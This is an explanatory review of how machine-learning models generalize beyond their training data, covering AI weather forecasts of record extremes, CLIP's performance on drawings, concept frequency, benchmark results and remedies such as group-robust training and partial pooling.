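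The comparison was between three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times (the time between the forecast and the event). For temperature, GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller errors at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less.

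The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if forecast temperatures at each place had soft upper and lower limits. With a hard upper limit, every extra degree above the record would add a full degree of error. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by far less, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

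Testing models only on extreme events that occurred can favour those that predict extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which a model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. The results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the same operational data as HRES.

### Rare events that AI models forecast well

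AI models do not fail on every unprecedented event. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the training data included similar rainfall elsewhere. That explanation would fit with FourCastNet's partial success across ocean basins. But we can't infer much from a single event about how often AI models succeed in such cases.

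An AI model can predict the paths of some kinds of unusual storm better than a physics-based model, and others worse. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with the European Centre's physics-based model on 104 Pacific cyclones. Pangu-Weather's errors in the storm's position were on average 9.4% larger for the 14 cyclones that turned suddenly, but 13.5% smaller for the 83 with ordinary paths and 32.9% smaller for the 7 that moved in a loop. Loops were rarer than sudden turns in this sample, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that sudden turns depend more on the fine structure near a storm's centre, which AI models tend to smooth out. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample included so few unusual storms.

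Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of AI models in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. They tested models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one, including Google DeepMind's FGN. They compared these with the European Centre's physics-based *ensemble*, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. A model scored well if its forecasts clustered around a storm's actual position. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025.

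The researchers had started with 53 storms and left out those that appeared in too few forecasts. The score also excludes any forecast in which the storm is missing. These exclusions probably don't explain FGN's lead, because the storm appeared in 79% of its forecasts, compared with 66% of those from the physics-based ensemble. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm.

But FGN underestimated the strength of those winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values on average. A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare, whereas its peak strength depends on rare conditions. Sun and colleagues' networks likewise predicted the paths of Category 5 storms but not their intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues selected every storm that reached hurricane strength, not just storms more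 intense than any in the training data, so their results are compatible with the failure on unseen intensities. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists that failure among the known weaknesses of AI weather models.

### Does extrapolation require the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. In their view, a fitted approximation will not generalize this way, no matter how accurate it is on familiar inputs or how large the network is.

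Even within the range of its training data, a ReLU network can only approximate a curve with straight segments. If a segment of width *h* joins two points on the curve *x*², the largest error between them is *h*²/4, which is about 0.06 for a width of 0.5 and 0.016 for a width of 0.25. More data and more segments reduce the error but never remove it. Beyond the last training point, the final segment continues in a straight line while *x*² curves away from it, so the error grows without limit.

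A ReLU network can represent the absolute value |*x*| exactly, because the function consists of two straight lines. When trained on an interval around zero, such a network extrapolates |*x*| with practically no error. Accurate extrapolation also requires training data that include every kink. A network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth function cannot predict the 47 that follow, even though it could represent all 50.

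Rocha and colleagues extend the argument to models that learn a separate vector for each person or object. Such a model may learn who is whose grandparent within the families in its training data. But it has no vectors for the members of a new family, even though the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies to them too. Matrix factorization likewise has no vector for a new viewer.

The claim is close to true by definition if generalizing means giving exactly correct answers at any distance from the data, since a model that is right everywhere must compute the same function as the real process. Still, similar networks with similar training fail on *x*² but succeed on |*x*|, so poor training cannot be the whole explanation.

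HRES forecasts weather records better than the AI models do. It solves physical equations on a grid and uses simplified, fitted formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as those inside clouds. Rocha and colleagues hold that a prediction inherits the limits of every fitted component it depends on. HRES does not meet that standard, so the standard is too strict for judging whether a prediction is useful.

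FourCastNet is even further from the exact rule, since its forecasts violate a basic balance between pressure and wind near the centre of a cyclone, even when the model is trained on the full data. It still predicted many storms below 970 hPa in a basin where its training data contained none. These results better fit a graded version of the claim, in which a model extrapolates further when it shares more of the relevant structure with the real process.

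There is also evidence that networks can forecast ordinary weather accurately without computing the exact process that produces it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One remained skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forecasting counterpart remained skilful up to 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards should fail almost at once, because small errors grow extremely fast, so the networks were evidently not solving those equations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the networks' accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast processes, which means the networks avoid the errors that grow from those processes.

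Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that Kang and colleagues' results are an exception to the idea that errors grow without limit. But they argue that falling back on an average is also a failure to compute the real process, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number than an absurd one. The forecasts for Hurricane Lee support this concern. However, whether the average is dangerous depends on what it leads people to do, and in the experiment with rewards it led to abstention.

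The hardest practical problem is knowing whether a model has the right rule. Rocha and colleagues argue that a model restricted to the correct family of rules can identify which questions about inputs far from its training data that data already settles. In a test on an artificial wave pattern, the model could settle 56.3% of these distant questions. But the training data cannot confirm that the family is correct, just as the hospital's records of adults cannot show whether a trend with age continues into childhood.

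## Do more data and larger models remove the failures?

"More data" can mean more examples from the same distribution or examples from a wider one. If a hospital expands its records from 10,000 to a million, the number of examples of a 1-in-10,000 illness rises from about one to about a hundred, which will probably help a model diagnose the next such patient. But if the hospital admits only adults, the larger set still contains no children. Only examples from a wider distribution can fill gaps like this one. The largest models learn from so much of the web that when they handle an unusual input well, it is often unclear whether they extrapolated or had already seen something like it.

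### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on ordinary and shifted data to see how accuracy on the two is related. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. All 78 models with standard training were less accurate on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets. A model's accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on the new one.

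*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same regularity in more than 3,000 models across many kinds of shift, including satellite photographs from later years. The models lie close to a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on the *probit* scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose every model loses 0.6 on this scale when it moves from the first hospital to the second.

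| Accuracy at the first hospital | Probit | Probit minus 0.6 | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.73 | 96% |

The 99% model is more accurate than the 80% model at both hospitals, and the accuracy gap between the hospitals shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3. But the ratio of errors between the hospitals grows. The 80% model makes twice as many errors at the second hospital as at the first, and the 99% model makes about four times as many.

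For ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. In tests on CIFAR-10, kernel machines and nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, the length of training or the share of CIFAR-10 images it was trained on (from 1% to 80%) moved it along the line but not off it. Kernel machines and deep networks make very different predictions far from their training data, so the shared line suggests that these shifted test sets are still fairly close to that data.

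A model that does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict lies above the line. Taori and colleagues call the vertical distance *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy the line predicts. They fitted the line on the logit scale, which is very similar to the probit scale. In their example, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but if the line is the one in the table, its effective robustness is 1 point and the first model's is 15.

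High effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful. On a test with video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable networks without that training.

Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues examined gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on a larger and more varied dataset, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes rather than the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so dataset size alone was not enough.

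### Where the line breaks

For some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in breast tissue and tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. A designer who collected more data from the familiar hospitals could raise accuracy there without knowing how accuracy at the new hospital would change.

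*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can even become negative when noisy data is combined with *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the right answer. A model might, for example, use the hour of admission to fit a mislabelled patient. This may do little harm at the first hospital but cause errors at a second one with a different admissions schedule.

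A normal-looking average can also mask a reversal. Suppose model A is less accurate than model B on ordinary data, and the hospital tests both on 1,000 shifted cases. In one group of 750 cases, A gets 600 right and B gets 585. In the remaining 250, A gets 100 right and B gets 200. B is more accurate overall, with 785 right to A's 700, as the line would predict, but it is less accurate than A on the group that makes up three quarters of the cases.

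Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for subsets of shifted images on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. They then used an optimization procedure to look for a subset of a given size with this pattern, and checked the subset on separate models.

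The reversal covered the largest share of a test set in chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In a test with sketches of objects, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of about 250 of the 3,929 images.

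The correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used to choose the images differed in design from those used to check the correlation.

But a search for subsets where the correlation reverses will favour images that produce a reversal, and the researchers tested the subsets on new models but not on new images. A hospital could not have identified the affected patients in advance. Some recorded traits, such as certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, were more common in the X-ray subset, but most of the datasets have no such records. A negative correlation also does not show how many more errors the better models make. In the conference version of the paper, which is more careful than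 the first, Salaudeen and colleagues write only that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried models that learn from images and captions together. The correlations between these models' accuracies on the same subsets and on the ordinary images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have been trained on all of these public images, or both sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

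### Has CLIP extrapolated or seen more?

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples for the task.

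CLIP lies far above the line for models trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, an ImageNet-trained model with 68% accuracy on ordinary test photographs would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, but a version of CLIP with about the same accuracy on photographs gets 50% of the sketches right.

But the web contains many drawings. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so researchers test explanations of its performance by training their own copies on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Sketches with a duplicate were classified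 correctly up to 69% of the time, and those with no similar counterpart 35% of the time.

To test how much these images mattered, they first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above what the ImageNet line predicts. They concluded that similar training images could not be the main reason for CLIP's performance.

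Their method deleted a training image only if it closely resembled a particular test sketch. For a test sketch of a dog, it deleted similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals. As the researchers pointed out, CLIP could therefore still learn what sketches look like in general.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or *renditions*, a category that includes sketches, paintings and cartoons. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's reduced training set were renditions. Then they trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned-up versions of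 12 test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, although it did slightly better on natural images. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew. They conclude that most of CLIP's apparent extrapolation to drawings came from having seen drawings in training.

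CLIP was right 17.8% of the time, while guessing among hundreds of classes would be right less than 1% of the time, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

The classifier that picked out natural images was about 98% precise, so up to about a million of the 57 million images may not have been purely natural. Any renditions among them would have helped the model, so its accuracy without them could be even lower than 17.8%. More seriously, the study covers only one model design and one change of style, and its largest training set is a fraction of the size of today's. Because the ratio was stable, the result plausibly holds for larger sets, but nobody can check this for a model whose training images are secret.

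### How many examples does a concept need?

A concept can appear in the training data but too rarely for the model to learn it well. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number of examples. The study took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in five training datasets of 3 to 400 million images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture.

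They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples improved it by roughly the same amount. For example, if a model gets 30% accuracy on a concept with 100 training images and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, it would need 100,000 images to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

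This matters because more than two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets, even though different groups had collected and filtered them differently. Correlations between datasets in how often each concept appeared ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Simply gathering more of the web will mostly add images of concepts that are already common.

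Models might do better on frequent concepts only because having more training images makes it more likely that one closely resembles a test image. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

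These experiments do not fully separate rarity from difficulty, because they did not vary the number of examples of a single concept while keeping everything else fixed. An animal that few people photograph may also be hard to distinguish from its relatives. The artificial dataset makes difficulty a less likely explanation, because its concepts were common and rare in a different pattern, but the exact slope of the trend could still partly reflect difficulty.

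Larger models reduced the problem somewhat. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and eggnog. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose. Models trained on undisclosed data also did worse on the rare concepts. This fits the explanation that models do worse on concepts that are rare in their training data, though nobody outside the companies can check how often these concepts appeared in the undisclosed data.

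A model might need fewer examples if it could recognize new combinations of objects it had learned separately. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested this with photographs of objects that had appeared only separately in CLIP's training data. How often each object had appeared predicted how well CLIP did, which suggests that CLIP can recognize new combinations if each object is common enough in the training data.

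How often objects appear together in the training data still affects accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this with *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of how often two concepts occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If two objects are each in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually occur together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the measure is ln(10), or about 2.3. The measure is negative for pairs that occur together less often than chance. For artificial images of paired objects, its correlation with CLIP's accuracy was 0.99, and accuracy differed by 18 points between pairs with high and low values. A correlation this high probably reflects averages over many images, because single images vary much more. Larger models brought only limited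 gains. The 22-year-old with the heart marker of an 80-year-old is also a rare combination of this kind.

### When a new test is not new

The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch were new to models trained on ImageNet but not to CLIP. A test can also look new to people but resemble the training data, even when no test examples have leaked into it. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models that predict properties of materials, such as their energy. They trained the models without any compounds that contain a certain element, then tested them on those compounds. In other tests they did the same with a whole row or column of the periodic table, or with one type of crystal structure.

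Many of these tests turned out to be interpolation, because the training data still covered the region containing the removed materials. A model trained without bromine compounds, for example, may have been trained on many chlorine compounds, which often behave similarly. Good results on such a test show that the model can handle a new element, but not what it would do with a material unlike any in its training data.

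Some researchers call a prediction interpolation if it was accurate and extrapolation if it wasn't. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in a method for calculating the properties of molecules and materials, notes that the distinction "is judged only after application". Under this definition, no experiment could refute the claim that models fail when they extrapolate. To test the claim, researchers need a measure of distance that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded.

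### Language models and unfamiliar tasks

The same difficulty affects a well-known claim about language models. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers" and will fail on inputs far enough from its training examples. One of his examples is a crash involving a car with driver-assistance software and an overturned double trailer. He quotes an engineer who said the software had not been trained on pictures of trailers in that position.

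Marcus traces the claim to his experiments in the 1990s with small three-layer networks, which generalized modestly near their training examples and went wrong far from them. He thinks they failed because networks learn from similarity to examples and have no good way to acquire abstract rules. A person who knows the rule "add -ed" can form the past tense of a new verb, however unusual it sounds. Marcus therefore favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and he argues that nobody who understands the problem can believe that human-level AI is near.

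Several results support the first part of Marcus's argument, including the failures of FourCastNet when trained without strong cyclones and of CLIP when trained without drawings. But he doesn't say how far from the training data is "far enough". When a language model fails on a slightly altered word problem, someone who can't see the training data can't tell whether the problem was far from that data or the model made a mistake on a problem close to it.

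Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studies *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then changed the type of task, the length of the problem or its chain of reasoning, and the format of the question. They call this reasoning "a brittle mirage" once it goes beyond the training distribution.

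This is good evidence that a model can learn to produce convincing steps without learning a procedure that works for other tasks or lengths. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because they are trained on much of the web rather than only a few artificial tasks, and that data may include many related procedures and formats. Wider training could make failures less common either because the model learns more general procedures or because fewer tasks fall outside the training distribution.

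Commercial models have improved quickly on tasks meant to be new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the benchmark was released, the best score of any leading model was 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026, revised in April). Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

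The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard *harness*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and the Standard one works the same way for every company's models, so its result is the right one for comparing them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, so part of the remaining failure depended on the software around the model.

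These scores are strong evidence against the idea that failures on unfamiliar tasks are permanent. Anyone who concluded from the March results that such models could not learn the rules of a new puzzle would have been wrong within six months. The scores do not show that more data or larger models caused the improvement, because companies also change their training methods between models. They also do not settle the argument with Marcus about mechanism, because a system that solves a puzzle by writing and running a program, for instance, is already using explicit rules of the kind he recommends.

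It is also unclear how unfamiliar the puzzles were by September. The foundation scores models on unpublished puzzles, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions. But once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its sample puzzles or build thousands of similar ones. That would be a legitimate way to improve a model, though it would also bring the test closer to the training distribution. The two CLIP studies suggest that similar examples can help even without close matches, since deleting the closest matches to the test sketches had little effect and deleting every drawing had a large one. A comparable experiment on GPT-6 Astra would require its training data, which OpenAI has not released.

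## Does dividing the data into groups help?

A hospital whose model does badly on young patients could train a separate model for them. The new model would not also have to fit the older majority, but it would be trained on far fewer records.

### What splitting costs

For least-squares regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the features, the cost of having fewer records follows an exact formula. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, restate the classical result for features that follow bell curves. With *d* features, *n* training cases and noise of variance σ² in the outcomes, errors in the fitted weights increase the average squared error on new cases by

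$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

provided that *n* is greater than *d* + 1.

With 20 features and a noise variance of 1, one model trained on 1,000 cases has an estimation error of 20/979, or about 0.02. If the hospital splits the cases into ten groups of 100, each group's model has an estimation error of 20/79, or about 0.25. Splitting therefore reduces the total error only if ignoring the differences between groups adds more than about 0.23 to the shared model's error. When the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, an increase of 0.23 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.11 between each of a group's weights and the matching shared weight. With ten times as much data, the increase needed to justify splitting falls from 0.23 to about 0.02.

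The small, unusual groups that may benefit most from their own models have the least data to train them. The estimation error rises from 0.69 with 50 cases to 2.2 with 30 and 20 with 22. A group of 15 cases cannot support its own model, because infinitely many sets of 20 weights fit 15 cases perfectly. Simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov show that the formula understates the error in small samples when extreme feature values are more common than in a bell curve.

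In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used hospital records to compare separate models for each patient group with one model for everyone. They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and predicted outcomes such as death in hospital. The separate models rarely did better. In the largest database, with 212,140 patients, the only improvement in predicting death was better calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) for two age groups under 45. Even a large group can contain little information about a rare outcome. For example, the database had 24,638 patients aged 18 to 29, but only about 170 of them died.

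A shared model can also learn how groups differ if its inputs describe them. Traditional models of river flow get worse when fitted to many river basins at once. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained one network on 531 basins and gave it each basin's fixed characteristics along with the weather. The network did better than traditional models fitted to each basin separately. They changed the type of model as well as the grouping, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from sharing data. But separate models can't use what is learned from other groups, as FourCastNet did when it carried skill from cyclones in one ocean to those in another.

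### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

If nobody knows the right groups, designers can run a clustering algorithm and train a local model for each cluster. The *k-means* algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its cases. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of cluster-specific diagnostic models for osteoporosis*, used K-means to divide 3,806 patients with chronic kidney disease into three clusters. The smallest cluster had 127 patients, 95 of them in the training data, and by far the worst kidney function. The researchers considered this too few patients for a model and trained models only for the other two clusters. They note that fractures are especially common in advanced kidney disease, so the patients without a model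 were probably among those who most needed one.

The two local models did not clearly improve on a global model. A measure of how many more patients a model classifies correctly rose by 0.006 in one cluster and fell by 0.015 in the other. This may be because k-means groups patients with similar measurements, whether or not those measurements relate to osteoporosis differently in each group. If the relation is the same in every group, splitting the data only leaves each model with less to train on.

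### Borrowing from the whole

*Partial pooling* is a compromise in which each group has its own estimate, but a group with little data stays close to the overall one. To estimate a group's average outcome, for example, the method gives the group's own data a weight of

$$w=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the overall average a weight of 1 − *w*. Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance within groups, and τ² is the variance of the true group averages around the overall average. The penalty in matrix factorization has the same effect on a viewer with few ratings.

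The table shows the expected squared error when σ² is 1, τ² is 0.25 and the overall average is known.

| Cases in the group | Group's own average | Overall average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.010 |

Averaged over groups, partial pooling is at least as good as either alternative at every group size, but it can be worse for an exceptional group. Suppose a group's true average is 2 above the overall average, which is four standard deviations of the true group averages. With four cases, partial pooling gives the group's data a weight of one half, so the estimate is too low by 1 on average. Its expected squared error is 1.06, compared with 0.25 for the group's own average.

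Designers can also apply partial pooling to the weights in a regression, which lets them fit the group of 15 cases. The benefit is small, though, because if the group's weights differ from the shared ones by about 0.11 each, partial pooling only reduces the loss from 0.23 to about 0.20.

### Where does a case that fits no group go?

Local models need a rule that assigns each new case to one of them. Designers derive this rule from ordinary cases, and it usually has no option for "none of these". Suppose a hospital has one model for young adults, whose average age is 30, and one for older patients, whose average age is 75. If the rule picks the model with the nearer average age, a six-year-old goes to the young-adult model. A rule that gives probabilities can even assign the child to that model with a higher probability than any young adult, as happened with the linear support vector machine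 and pneumonia.

A *mixture-of-experts* network learns the division and the local models together. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that computes a weight for each expert from the input. The output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. To save computation, language models of this kind run only the few experts with the highest weights for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

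*Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey of these networks for satellite data, warns that the router can send unfamiliar images to experts that were not trained for such conditions, which leads to confident errors. Clouds or missing radar data can also make the router rely on misleading signals.

Routers can choose poor experts even when better ones are available. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, compared the router's choices in trained language models with random alternatives that needed the same amount of computation. They scored each choice by the probability that the model then gave to the next token of a verified solution. The router chose well when the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard problems, its preferences did not predict which experts would do better, although better choices consistently existed.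 Retraining only the final layer's router changed two models' results on mathematics competitions. These tokens were difficult rather than out-of-distribution, so the study is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

Several remedies help less when an input is unfamiliar. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, store expert choices that worked well and reuse them for similar tokens. If the store contains nothing similar, their method uses the original router. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) describes a method that runs more experts when the router spreads its weights widely. On harder or more ambiguous inputs it was 53.1% accurate, compared with 50.3% when the network always ran four experts. This method cannot help with an input like the six-year-old, for which the router gives most of the weight to the wrong expert.

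Designers can also train the experts to cope with bad routing. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) reports that replacing the router's top choices with middle-ranked experts raised the loss 4.3% less in a model trained this way than in an ordinary one. On 60,000 examples from unfamiliar benchmarks, the training made the experts more equal in quality but hardly changed the average loss.

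### One model that uses the groups in training

Designers can avoid routing by training one model for everyone and using the groups only during training. Sagawa and colleagues did this with *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The method needs a group label for every training example but not for new cases.

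Suppose the hospital has 9,900 older patients and 100 young ones. Model A has an average loss of 0.10 on the older patients and 2.0 on the young ones, while model B has losses of 0.15 and 0.5. Ordinary training selects A because its overall loss is 0.12, compared with 0.15 for B. Group DRO selects B because the loss on its worst group is 0.5, compared with 2.0 for A.

A large network can fit every training example. The training loss of every group is then close to zero, so group DRO can improve little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. The table shows their results on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

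| Training | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

On the celebrity photographs, group DRO made no difference to worst-group accuracy when the network fitted every training image (41.1% with or without it). With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3%.

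*Balanced sampling* is simpler. Designers can draw examples from small groups more often, or discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

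They argue that the network had already learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight. To test this, they trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It was only 38.4% accurate on the worst group, but about 94% accurate when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had previously trained on ImageNet, where it may have learned much about birds.

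Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the earlier layers never extracted. In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and the digit always matched the right answer. The network then learned much less about the vehicles. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical images, retraining can help the groups on which the model does worst but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

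### Comparisons with equal tuning

A new method can look better than an old one because its designers spent more effort tuning its settings. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data kept out of training.

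| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| Drawing small groups more often | 87.6% | 78.4% |
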